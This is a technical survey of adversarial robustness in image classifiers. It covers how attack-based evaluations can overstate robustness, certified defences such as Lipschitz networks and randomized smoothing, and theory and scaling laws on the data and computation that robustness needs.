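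The network had learned to defeat one particular attack. When Shaeiri and colleagues used a more careful attack during training, the training loss doubled and accuracy under that attack was only 30%. They suspect that training at a budget of 0.5 would fail altogether, as it should, if the attack were accurate enough.

At smaller budgets, no such check exists, and a false score can look like progress. Preprocessing defences, which compress, filter or otherwise change the image before it reaches the classifier, are especially prone to this. A non-adaptive test attacks the classifier as if the defence weren't there, then passes the attacked image through the defence. Accuracy goes up if the defence disturbs the perturbation, but an attacker who knew about the defence would have chosen a different perturbation, so the result is very weak evidence of robust accuracy.

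In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) placed a set of small trained filters in front of an ImageNet classifier. The filters make the gradients point in different directions, which makes it hard to find one perturbation that works through all of them. Against AutoAttack at 4/255, with an attacker who knew only the classifier behind the filters, accuracy was 74.30%. This is 12 points above the ImageNet record, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 74.30% measures how well the filters disrupt an attack aimed at the classifier alone.

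Guesmi and Shafique also ran adaptive attacks, which are the right way to test such a defence. An adaptive attacker computes gradients through the whole system. If one part has no useful gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique removed MeanSparse's lead on CIFAR-10. If a part is random, the attacker averages over many runs.

CLIP can lose far more accuracy to a direct attack than to one designed to fool another version of CLIP. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) perturbed images by 1/255 to fool one version of CLIP, then tested a second version on them. The second version kept most of its accuracy without any adversarial training. Xing and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP keeps almost none under a direct attack at the same budget.

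Even an attack with full access to a network can fail if it is too simple. Xing and colleagues retested TGA-ZSR, an earlier method for fine-tuning CLIP. Against ten steps of PGD at 1/255, it scored 37.93%, the best of the earlier methods they compared, but it scored only 0.07% against AutoAttack. The other fine-tuned models' scores differed by at most about two percentage points between the two attacks.

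AutoAttack's gradient-based components can also fail. Yadav and colleagues found that one type of kernel classifier, built from random features, kept high accuracy under gradient-based attacks even at very large budgets. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, reduced that accuracy substantially. Gradient-free attacks normally do worse than attacks that use the exact gradient, so when one does better, the gradients are misleading.

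Addepalli and colleagues checked their networks for this problem. Gradient attacks lowered accuracy more than gradient-free ones, and accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack fell to zero as the budget grew. Their low scores at 16/255 are therefore more credible than much higher scores from defences that haven't passed such tests.

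## What has been proved about trained networks at larger radii

At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can set each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to any of 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. No attack can try them all, so only a certificate, which covers every permitted perturbation at once, can prove that an image is safe. An image's certified radius is the largest budget that a certificate covers for it.

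Low certified accuracy can mean that a network is fragile or just that the proof method is weak. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives linear classifiers as an example of fragility that can be measured exactly. A simple formula gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and that distance may be tiny.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network computes a score for each class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Its margin on an image is the gap between the two highest scores. Its Lipschitz constant L is the most that the list of scores can change, in the ℓ2 norm, per unit of ℓ2 change in the image. The certified radius is then

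$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The √2 appears because an attacker shrinks the margin most by lowering the highest score and raising the second highest by the same amount. If the vector of scores moves a Euclidean distance t, the margin shrinks by at most √2 t.

A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to remove it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

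Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but usually a very loose one. The bound is tight only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers stretched most. In an example from *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), the product is 236, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.03. Bounding L separately around each image made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger.

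Another solution is to build the network from layers whose constants are exactly 1. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so many such layers in a row still have a constant of 1. *LipNeXt* trains these matrices with steps that keep them orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in the paper that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

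Training also has to produce large margins, which lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for a radius of 0.14 and another for a radius of 1. The first had a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the second 41.0%.

Software errors can invalidate these proofs. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples than that figure allows. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large.

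### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed the standard form of randomized smoothing in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an existing network, and answers with the most common label. If p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the second most common, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

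For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz property of the noise. As Brau and colleagues explain, moving an image by a distance t changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most t/σ, whatever the network. The leading label's value can therefore fall by at most t/σ and its rival's can rise by at most t/σ, so the two can't become equal before t reaches R.

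In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, which limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and an allowed error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote proves only that p_A is at least 99.93%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 3.8σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier at three noise levels:

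| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. They don't show that the classifier fails at those radii. More noise raises the ceiling but hides more of the image.

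Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each image. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose it, and that classifier's certificate guarantees that small perturbations don't change the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. After fine-tuning, this method certified 45.27% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 6.65% at 2.0. It certified more images than the fixed σ of 1.0 at both radii, but fewer than a fixed σ of 0.5 at the 0.5 radius.

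Many recent versions of randomized smoothing first remove the added noise with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to clean up noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) found that the cleaned images still differ from the ones the classifier learned from. Its method searches for noise that leaves especially misleading errors after cleaning, then trains the classifier on the cleaned images. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 to 46.6%, compared with 42.8% for fine-tuning on random noise.

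### Bound propagation and exact verification

Bound propagation passes the whole set of permitted images through the network at once. The simplest version records only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Suppose two units copy the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is always 0, but the recorded ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2 because they don't reflect that the copies are always equal. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate until the bounds are useless. Better versions track linear relations between units, which takes more computation.

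Exact verification splits the problem into cases. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once this is fixed for every unit, the network is linear and easy to check. But if k units could do either, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, so exact verification soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

### Certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm

The smoothing results in this table are from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

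| Dataset and method | Clean | Certified accuracy (ℓ2 radius) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 54.6% (0.75), 46.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt for large radii | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0), 56% (1.5) |
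| ImageNet, smoothing with more noise | 68% | 40% (2.0), 29% (3.0) |

LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but smoothing loses less accuracy as the radius grows. An older smoothing method, SmoothAdv, is still slightly more accurate at the smaller radii, with 74.9% at 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5. The ImageNet smoothing figures come from 100 images, so each could easily be off by several points. Sun and colleagues certified 48.0% at a radius of 1.0.

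Smoothing is also far slower than a Lipschitz network, which needs a single pass per image. Sun and colleagues report that the standard smoothing method takes about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lipschitz certificates are about 600 times faster than smoothing for labelling every pixel of a street scene.

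On CIFAR-10, accuracy measured under attack is higher than certified accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. RobustBench lists a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues with about 85% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 22 points above the best certified accuracy here. At a budget of 1, smoothing certifies a higher accuracy than the 34.54% that Addepalli and colleagues' network reached under attack, but they trained that network only against ℓ∞ attacks.

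The distances between images can't explain the low certified accuracy. CIFAR-10's separation radius is 1.375 in the ℓ2 norm. The scores in Yang and colleagues' nearest-image classifier have known Lipschitz constants, which are enough to certify every training image up to that radius. LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% of test images at less than a third of that radius.

The Lipschitz constraint is probably not the main obstacle at small radii either. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that networks with L = 1 can fit their training images robustly. The same architectures can classify new images well when robustness isn't required, but they fail to remain robust on new images.

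Some restrictions come from the method itself. When certificates are based on a global Lipschitz constant, one steep region reduces all of them, even if it is far from any photograph. Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

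### Certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm

Changing each of d values by ε produces an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. The table applies this conversion to the smoothing results and compares them with attack-based figures.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Method | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
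|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Training for certification | 93.32% | 93.96% (same network) |
| CIFAR-10, 2.3/255 | Smoothing | 62.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Smoothing | 8.8% | 73.71% (another network) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance network | 40.06% | 73.71% (another network) |
| ImageNet, just under 2/255 | Smoothing | 29% | 62.12% at 4/255 (another network) |

The method of Sun and colleagues certifies less than 9% at 8/255, so *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) is too generous at that radius when it describes ℓ∞ guarantees converted from Gaussian smoothing as state of the art. Bohang Zhang and colleagues reported the 40.06% in 2022. Each unit in their network outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its inputs and its weights, so the unit's Lipschitz constant in that norm is automatically 1.

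On MNIST, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack at radius 0.3. It reaches 87% at 0.4, though people no longer see the original digit in many images perturbed that much. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is more than 30 percentage points below the best accuracy measured under attack. Loose proofs may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different networks trained on different amounts of data.

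### Why more pixels hurt smoothing

Changing the shape of the noise can't remove the factor of √d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible base classifier, its typical size on nearly all pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. Kumar and colleagues proved a related limit in the same year.

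To see why, suppose an attacker shifts every value by ε in a fixed pattern of ups and downs. A base classifier could multiply each value by the sign of its shift and add the results. The shift then contributes εd to the sum, while independent noise of size σ contributes about σ√d. The noise can hide the shift only if σ is at least comparable to ε√d.

If a classifier gives the same label to 90% of the noisy copies of an image, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 1.36, which is more than the full range of pixel values (0 to 1). Certifying a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet requires a σ of 4.75.

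This is a limit on a type of proof. A smoothing certificate uses only the label probabilities, so it must hold for the worst base classifier that could have produced them. A particular classifier may therefore be much more robust than its certificate shows.

Extra pixels also do less harm when they repeat information. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged digits by turning each pixel into a b by b block of identical pixels. A classifier can average each block, which reduces the noise by a factor of b. It can therefore tolerate b times as much noise and certify b times the ℓ2 radius, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

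Photographs are somewhere in between, because neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical. Smoothing certifies more images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has many more classes. But ImageNet photographs are seven times as wide and as high, so their ℓ2 radii would have to be seven times as large to give the same ℓ∞ radii, and the increase is smaller than that.

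### The budget at which each image fails

For small networks, exact verification can find each image's critical ε, the largest budget it withstands. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured it for 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 training and 100 test images. They narrowed down the ℓ∞ budget by repeated halving, to within 0.002 in most cases, which took around three hours of processor time per image.

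For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images fail at fairly small budgets, while a few withstand budgets several times larger. With at most 100 images per sample, the test could have missed moderate departures.

The distribution of critical ε gives robust accuracy at every budget, since robust accuracy is the share of images whose critical ε is larger than the budget. Robust accuracy at a single budget can be misleading because the ranking of networks can change with the budget. At 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

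Adversarial training raised critical budgets across most of the distribution, including those of images that were already fairly robust. For the two fully connected MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues retrained, the critical budgets of test images no longer fitted a log-normal distribution after adversarial training. For one traffic-sign network, they fitted one only after adversarial training. A log-normal curve therefore can't safely be used to predict how an adversarially trained network will behave at larger budgets.

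Adversarial training also made verification harder. For one MNIST network, the share of test images with an unresolved check near the critical budget rose from 5% to 35%. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the verifier couldn't complete any check on 62% of the images within its time and memory limits. Exact critical budgets are therefore unavailable for the large CIFAR-10 networks that hold the attack-based records.

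The MNIST measurements also help show how much fragility depends on the image and how much on the network. If some images were inherently fragile, different networks should fail on them first. The rank correlation between two networks' critical budgets (1 when both order the images identically, 0 when the orders are unrelated) averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so much of the variation depends on the network. Even one of the most robust of the 12 networks failed on a third of its correctly classified training images at a budget of 0.04, about a ninth of MNIST's separation radius.

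## Whether more data, larger models and more computation close the gap

An adversarially trained network can be robust on nearly all of its training images and still fail on most new ones. Yang and colleagues found a gap of 50 percentage points between training and test accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the budgets they used for the other datasets, the gap was 26 points on SVHN, 8 on Restricted ImageNet and under 3 on MNIST. The gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6 points with ordinary training and 16 with adversarial training.

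Learning from limited data is therefore the likely obstacle at 8/255. Networks trained with the test images reached high robust accuracy at that budget, so network size, optimisation and conflicts between images don't prevent it.

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training so the network can't depend on just a few of them.

| Dataset and method | Robust test accuracy, without and with dropout | Gap, without and with dropout |
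|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 43.51%, 43.07% | 49.94, 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.58%, 52.32% | 42.65, 26.49 |
| SVHN, standard adversarial training | 54.17%, 57.90% | 25.74, 6.48 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 58.12%, 63.24% | 23.88, 5.97 |

Dropout shrank the gap between training and test accuracy in every case, but mostly because accuracy on the training images fell. With TRADES on SVHN, robust accuracy rose by 5 points on test images and fell by 13 on training images. With standard training on CIFAR-10, test accuracy didn't improve. Dropout therefore helps somewhat, but a small gap can also mean that a network fits its training data poorly.

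### How many examples robustness can require

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, the two classes follow normal distributions centred on opposite points, θ and −θ. Each of the d coordinates of θ has a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate is proportional to d^(1/4). One example is enough to learn a classifier with a clean error of at most 1%. For an error of at most 1% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget ε, up to ¼, the sufficient number of examples is proportional to

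$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

once ε is above about d^(−1/4)/4. No learning method can manage with substantially fewer, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the data. Leaving out constants, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Use one example as the weights of a weighted sum, with its signs reversed if it comes from the second class. The weights are then θ plus noise.
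2. On a new example, the contributions from θ add up to about d. The noise mostly cancels out, so the classifier is accurate.
3. An attacker shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. These shifts don't cancel. They change the sum by ε times the total size of the weights, which is mostly noise and comes to about d^(5/4).
4. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attacker's effect falls below d once n exceeds about ε²√d.

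For CIFAR-10, √d is only 55. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 6,000 times as many distinct images as CIFAR-10's training set contains and still reached only 74% robust accuracy, so this theoretical model probably explains only part of the shortfall.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs only one example, at any perturbation budget below 1. Schmidt and colleagues put a similar thresholding layer in front of an MNIST network and found that it needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

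Prach and Lampert constructed a much more extreme case. For any number of examples n, they describe a family of two-class problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple method learns to classify unmodified examples without error, but no learning method achieves 51% robust accuracy on average over the family. The construction works like this:

1. Each example has d values. The first d − 1 are each −1 or +1 at random, so they pick out one corner of a cube.
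2. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every corner. The family contains one problem for each possible rule.
3. The last value is tiny. It is +δ for one class and −δ for the other, so its sign gives the class of any unmodified example.
4. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the last value to 0. The classifier then has to work out the class from the corner.
5. A classifier that knows the rule can do this at any budget below 1, by rounding the first d − 1 values. But a learner knows the rule only for corners in its training data and has to guess at all others.

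With 50,000 examples, 23 values are enough to hold robust accuracy barely above 50%. The cube then has 4.2 million corners, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them.

The example resembles the grid that Li and colleagues used to show that robustness can require a huge network. It is an equally poor model of photographs, because the class of one corner gives no information about the class of its neighbours.

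Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, prove that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. The first model of Schmidt and colleagues has essentially 2^d candidates, so about d examples are enough. Prach and Lampert's family has one candidate for each way of labelling 2^(d−1) corners, so the logarithm is exponential in d. If photographs of each class resemble the output of a generative network of moderate size, the number of examples needed is much closer to the first case.

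### Whether CIFAR-10 is too small

Prach and Lampert also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They gave smaller subsets proportionally more passes, so every network received the same amount of computation. They measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, using networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains soon flattened.

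Training on the full dataset of 50,000 images gave about 62% accuracy. If the straight line continued, a million images would give about 84%. An earlier network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% with a million additional synthetic images and a carefully designed training method. So accuracy keeps rising with more data, but the gains appear to slow. They must slow eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Prach and Lampert's MNIST curve already flattens near the top.

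Prach and Lampert also tested whether CIFAR-10 has tiny but informative features like the last value in the construction. They kept only some of the images' 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained both an ordinary network and a Lipschitz-constrained one on the resulting data.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, constrained network |
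|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components hold 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them alone. An attacker can easily overwrite such small variations, so they are useless to a robust classifier. Photographs therefore contain weak features of the kind that Tsipras and colleagues assumed in their example of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The first 16 components vary so much that a network can use them to fit its training images robustly, but what it learns from them carries over poorly to new images. Most of the robust information that carries over seems to be in components 17 to 512.

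Network size is not the main obstacle here. After 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10's training images without data augmentation, a fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which is twice the customary budget and 73% of the separation radius. This suggests that the training method may have been why Dai and colleagues' networks failed on their own training images at larger ℓ2 budgets.

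Collecting enough images to have a close match for every new one would be infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 has about 28 intrinsic dimensions, based on how quickly the nearest training image gets closer as the dataset grows. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then need at least 10³¹ images for the closest one to typically be at an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Networks do better because they generalise from images that aren't close matches.

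### Scaling laws at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on model size and the amount and quality of training data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using nearly every image only once. The images came from seven versions of image generators. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst.

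They then fitted this formula for the loss on attacked test images, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that depends only on data quality. A fitted straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, converts the loss L into accuracy. The table applies both formulas at the record network's size and at unlimited size.

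| Weights and training images | FID | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million and 500 million | 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
| 366 million and 500 million | 0 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The first row agrees well with the record network's 73.71% under AutoAttack, but not exactly, because the formula is for a PGD attack that gives results about a point higher than AutoAttack, and because the network's training data also included some real images. The formula also fitted two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when estimating its constants.

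The laws also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network with 79 million weights, less than a third as many as the older one, then scored 71.59% with the same training computation, up from 70.69%.

Further progress by scaling would take a very large amount of computation. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Doing both would multiply the computation by about 370 and raise the record network's accuracy by about 5 points. Better synthetic images would raise accuracy almost as much without a larger network, but only if a generator could match real photographs perfectly.

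Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Training the record network took just over 10²¹ operations. By their formula, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images.

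### How far to trust the extrapolation

The human accuracy in this comparison, 90.46%, is a rough estimate from their labelling study. With the published constants, the fitted curve gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and never exceeds 89.8%, so 10³⁰ is where the curve comes close to the human estimate. A slightly different estimate would change the required computation enormously. On the same curve, reaching 85% would take many orders of magnitude less computation, while no amount would be enough to reach 91%.

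The plateau also depends on which formula is fitted to the data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the data in three ways, and the fits diverge well before the plateau. In this table, the middle column is for synthetic images with an FID of 1.76, and each loss is converted using Bartoldson and colleagues' straight line.

| Fit | Accuracy at 10²⁵ operations | Plateau with perfect data |
|---|---|---|
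| Power law without a floor | 88% | none |
| Formula above | 80% | 90% |
| Formula that also models overfitting to poor data | 79% | 87% |

At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the record network's computation, the fits already differ by up to 10 points. The fit without a floor can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%, but it shows that the existing runs don't determine where the curve bends.

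Converting loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. The largest runs behind the main fit had a loss of about 0.73 by the formula, so the estimated plateau depends on extending the straight line down to 0.48. Training also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%, so a network has a loss above zero even if it classifies every image correctly. A floor in the loss is therefore weak evidence that some images will always be misclassified.

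An earlier scaling law shows how far off such extrapolations can be. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, some with a million synthetic images. The best accuracy under AutoAttack grew with computation to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation added only about 1.4 points. Their best network scored 60.14%, and by that law, reaching 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached that accuracy with roughly 35 times the computation of the largest training recipe in the earlier study, because they had far more synthetic images and a better recipe.

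Details of the training recipe can matter as much as scale. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network that scored 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%. Under their scaling law, making up the difference with computation alone would take almost 400 times as much.

The plateau near 90% is thus a reasonable forecast for one type of network, one training method and improving data of the same kind. It isn't a limit on all classifiers, since the optimal robust error on CIFAR-10's own images is zero at 8/255. No one has tested the curve much beyond the point where Bartoldson and colleagues stopped, and their network still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking.

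### ImageNet

On ImageNet, robust accuracy has risen faster, and a good part of the early gains came from changes to the training recipe. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that a modified training method raised one transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 28.81% to 34.62%. A second transformer gained less than a point and reached 38.61%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 41.78%. Its changes to the usual recipe added more than 12 points, and the most helpful was altering the training images less. Standard transformer recipes crop, blend and distort images heavily, which helps clean accuracy but apparently makes adversarial training too hard.

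The ImageNet record at 4/255 has since risen from 41.78% to 62.12%. A gain of 20 points in about two years suggests that robustness is not close to a general ceiling, though ImageNet's usual budget is only half of CIFAR-10's. Accuracy at 4/255 is also a poor guide to accuracy at larger budgets, since the network that scored 41.78% fell to about zero at 16/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues leave open whether their scaling laws would hold for transformers on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers ImageNet-scale models, but its results don't resolve this. Its attackers have no access to the model's weights and can change an image by any amount, so the results don't correspond to any perturbation budget.

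### Whether computation is the obstacle

A dataset can contain enough information to identify a robust classifier without any practical method being able to extract it. The proof by Bubeck and colleagues that few examples can be enough relies on checking every candidate classifier, which could take exponential time. They also construct a task where no known shortcut seems to exist:

1. In most directions, examples of both classes follow the same normal distribution.
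2. In a few hidden directions, the two classes are far apart. A classifier that knows these directions can withstand large perturbations.
3. Within the hidden directions, each class has nearly the same averages, variances and higher moments as a normal distribution. Statistics computed from the data therefore reveal almost nothing about which directions to use.
4. A simple linear rule classifies unmodified examples correctly, but small perturbations defeat it.

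They prove that robust learning takes exponentially many steps for any method that, like gradient descent, relies on averages over the data, each known only to within a small error. A sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extends the result to all efficient methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In that task a robust classifier can withstand perturbations about as large as the examples themselves. A wide separation between classes therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a robust classifier, even with plenty of data.

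Nobody has shown that the classes of photographs are hidden in this way, and the scaling experiments suggest they are not. In the artificial tasks, no practical amount of additional data would raise an efficient learner much above chance, whereas more data has steadily improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Computational hardness might still explain why the improvement is so slow, but there is no direct evidence for that.

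*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the attacker's task with the trainer's. An attacker needs to find one perturbation that works, which is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks. A trainer needs to find weights for which no perturbation works, which is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ. Most theorists believe that even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly could not solve every problem in Σ₂ᴾ efficiently. The training problem is this hard even if the network has to be robust on only a single image.

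These are worst-case results, based on networks that encode logical formulas. In practice, adversarial training makes networks robust on more than 90% of CIFAR-10's training images at 8/255, so typical cases must be much easier. Attacking a network is also easier than the theorem might suggest. Marro and Lombardi found that, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the best of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2% to 5% on average.

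### Scaling at larger budgets

Each of these scaling laws covers a single budget, and we found no published fit across several budgets. The closest is an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, who varied the size of the training set and tested CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At each budget, the networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. Schmidt and colleagues plotted the curves but didn't fit a formula, and they didn't test beyond the customary budget of 8/255.

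Above 8/255, only networks of fixed size have been scored. The small CIFAR-10 network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* lost 25 points of accuracy under AutoAttack when the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255. We can't tell from that drop which term of the scaling formula grows with the budget, and this makes a large difference to whether scaling can close the gap.

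If only the data requirement grew, in proportion to ε² as in the normal-distribution model, going from 8/255 to 16/255 would take four times as many images for the same result. Without the extra images, the data term would rise by 38%, given the exponent of 0.23 that Bartoldson and colleagues found. Their record network would lose only about 2 points, which more data could recover. If the floor rose by 0.2 instead, the network would lose 15 points, and neither more data of the same quality nor a larger network could recover them.

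The small network lost more than in either case, but it trained on only 50,000 real images, and a lack of data matters much more at that scale. Its losses could come from the data term, the floor or both. The exponents may also change with the budget. If they do, even the best balance between model size and data at 16/255 is unknown.
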